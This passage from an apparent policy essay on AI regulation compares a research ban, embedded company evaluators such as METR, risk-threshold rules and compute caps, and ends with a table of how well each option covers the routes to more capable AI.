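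In principle, such a ban covers everything that counting chips misses, including new forms of reinforcement learning and ways to reason with less compute, but it is very hard to verify. A researcher can work out an idea on paper, test it on a few chips and describe it in a message, with no data centre for inspectors to visit. Governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and records of what known experts are working on, and would never be sure they had found everyone. The US failed to restrict even the RSA algorithm, and machine learning has far more researchers and ideas.

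The tools for checking chips are not ready either. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres restart for permitted work.

A ban would also harm science. Machine learning has advanced largely through open publication, and a method that makes a frontier model cheaper to train may also help a hospital run a small model on its own computer. Governments would need censors who could tell which papers were dangerous, and officials could use the same power against research they disliked. Safety research would suffer too, since much of it studies how models learn.

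A ban on research would be hard to justify unless ideas that take little compute to test could lead to catastrophe on their own. Supporters can argue that even an imperfect ban would slow dangerous research by forcing it into secrecy, since open publication spreads a method to everyone within days. But most of the methods that have mattered needed tests at scale before anyone knew their value, and a limit on experiment compute would slow those tests without regulating what people may think or publish.

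### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these measures depend on facts that only developers know. Embedded evaluators are independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as compute allocation. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations the next month in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

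Evaluators with this access can see algorithmic progress directly. They could make the comparison that Davidson asks companies to publish and tell the regulator only how many times more efficient the methods have become. A legislature could then lower its compute threshold at the right rate without learning any trade secrets. Evaluators could also test unreleased models, which matter most if a company uses its best systems for its own research.

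METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic shows the current extent of such access. METR was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list important evidence it couldn't discuss. Even with access, METR couldn't settle every question, because much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

A government could give evaluators a legal right to share the full, unredacted evidence with a regulator that keeps it confidential. Somebody other than the company and its chosen evaluator could then check the result, and the company's competitors would learn nothing new. Under voluntary agreements, companies can also stop cooperating when the findings become inconvenient.

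Lifland and colleagues would eventually give outside assessors much more responsibility. In their preferred system, the law sets a maximum level of risk, for example a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, and independent assessors judge whether each company is below it. Even this limit would be far from safe, since a constant 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. Such a rule would cover every route to greater capability and reward companies for choosing safer methods. But nobody can measure this risk the way they measure loss or chip-hours, and Lifland and colleagues admit that a malicious or incompetent government could more easily abuse a rule based on judgement.

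Evaluators can watch only companies that let them in or that the law can reach. Neither evaluators nor research-compute accounts would cover a hidden cluster of a few hundred old chips. To deal with developers outside the system, governments still have to find the chips, restrict access to strong teacher models or prepare defences against what the developers might build.

The table compares how well each option would cover the main ways of making AI more capable, assuming that someone enforces it.

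| Option | Larger training runs | Better algorithms on the same chips | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | More inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling compute threshold | Yes | If the regulator knows the rate | Yes, if the law counts it | Rarely | No |
| Developer's size or research spending | At large companies | At large companies | At large companies | At large companies | At large companies |
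| Tested capability | Yes, after training | Yes, after training | Yes | Yes | If tests allow enough compute |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Yes | In pretraining only | No | Rarely | No |
| Cap on research compute | Yes | Yes, except cheap ideas | Yes | Slightly, because it needs little compute | Only for capabilities research |
| Ban on some research | No, needs a separate cap | In principle, but hard to verify | New methods only | New methods only | New methods only |
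| Embedded evaluators | At participating companies | At participating companies | At participating companies | At participating companies | At participating companies |
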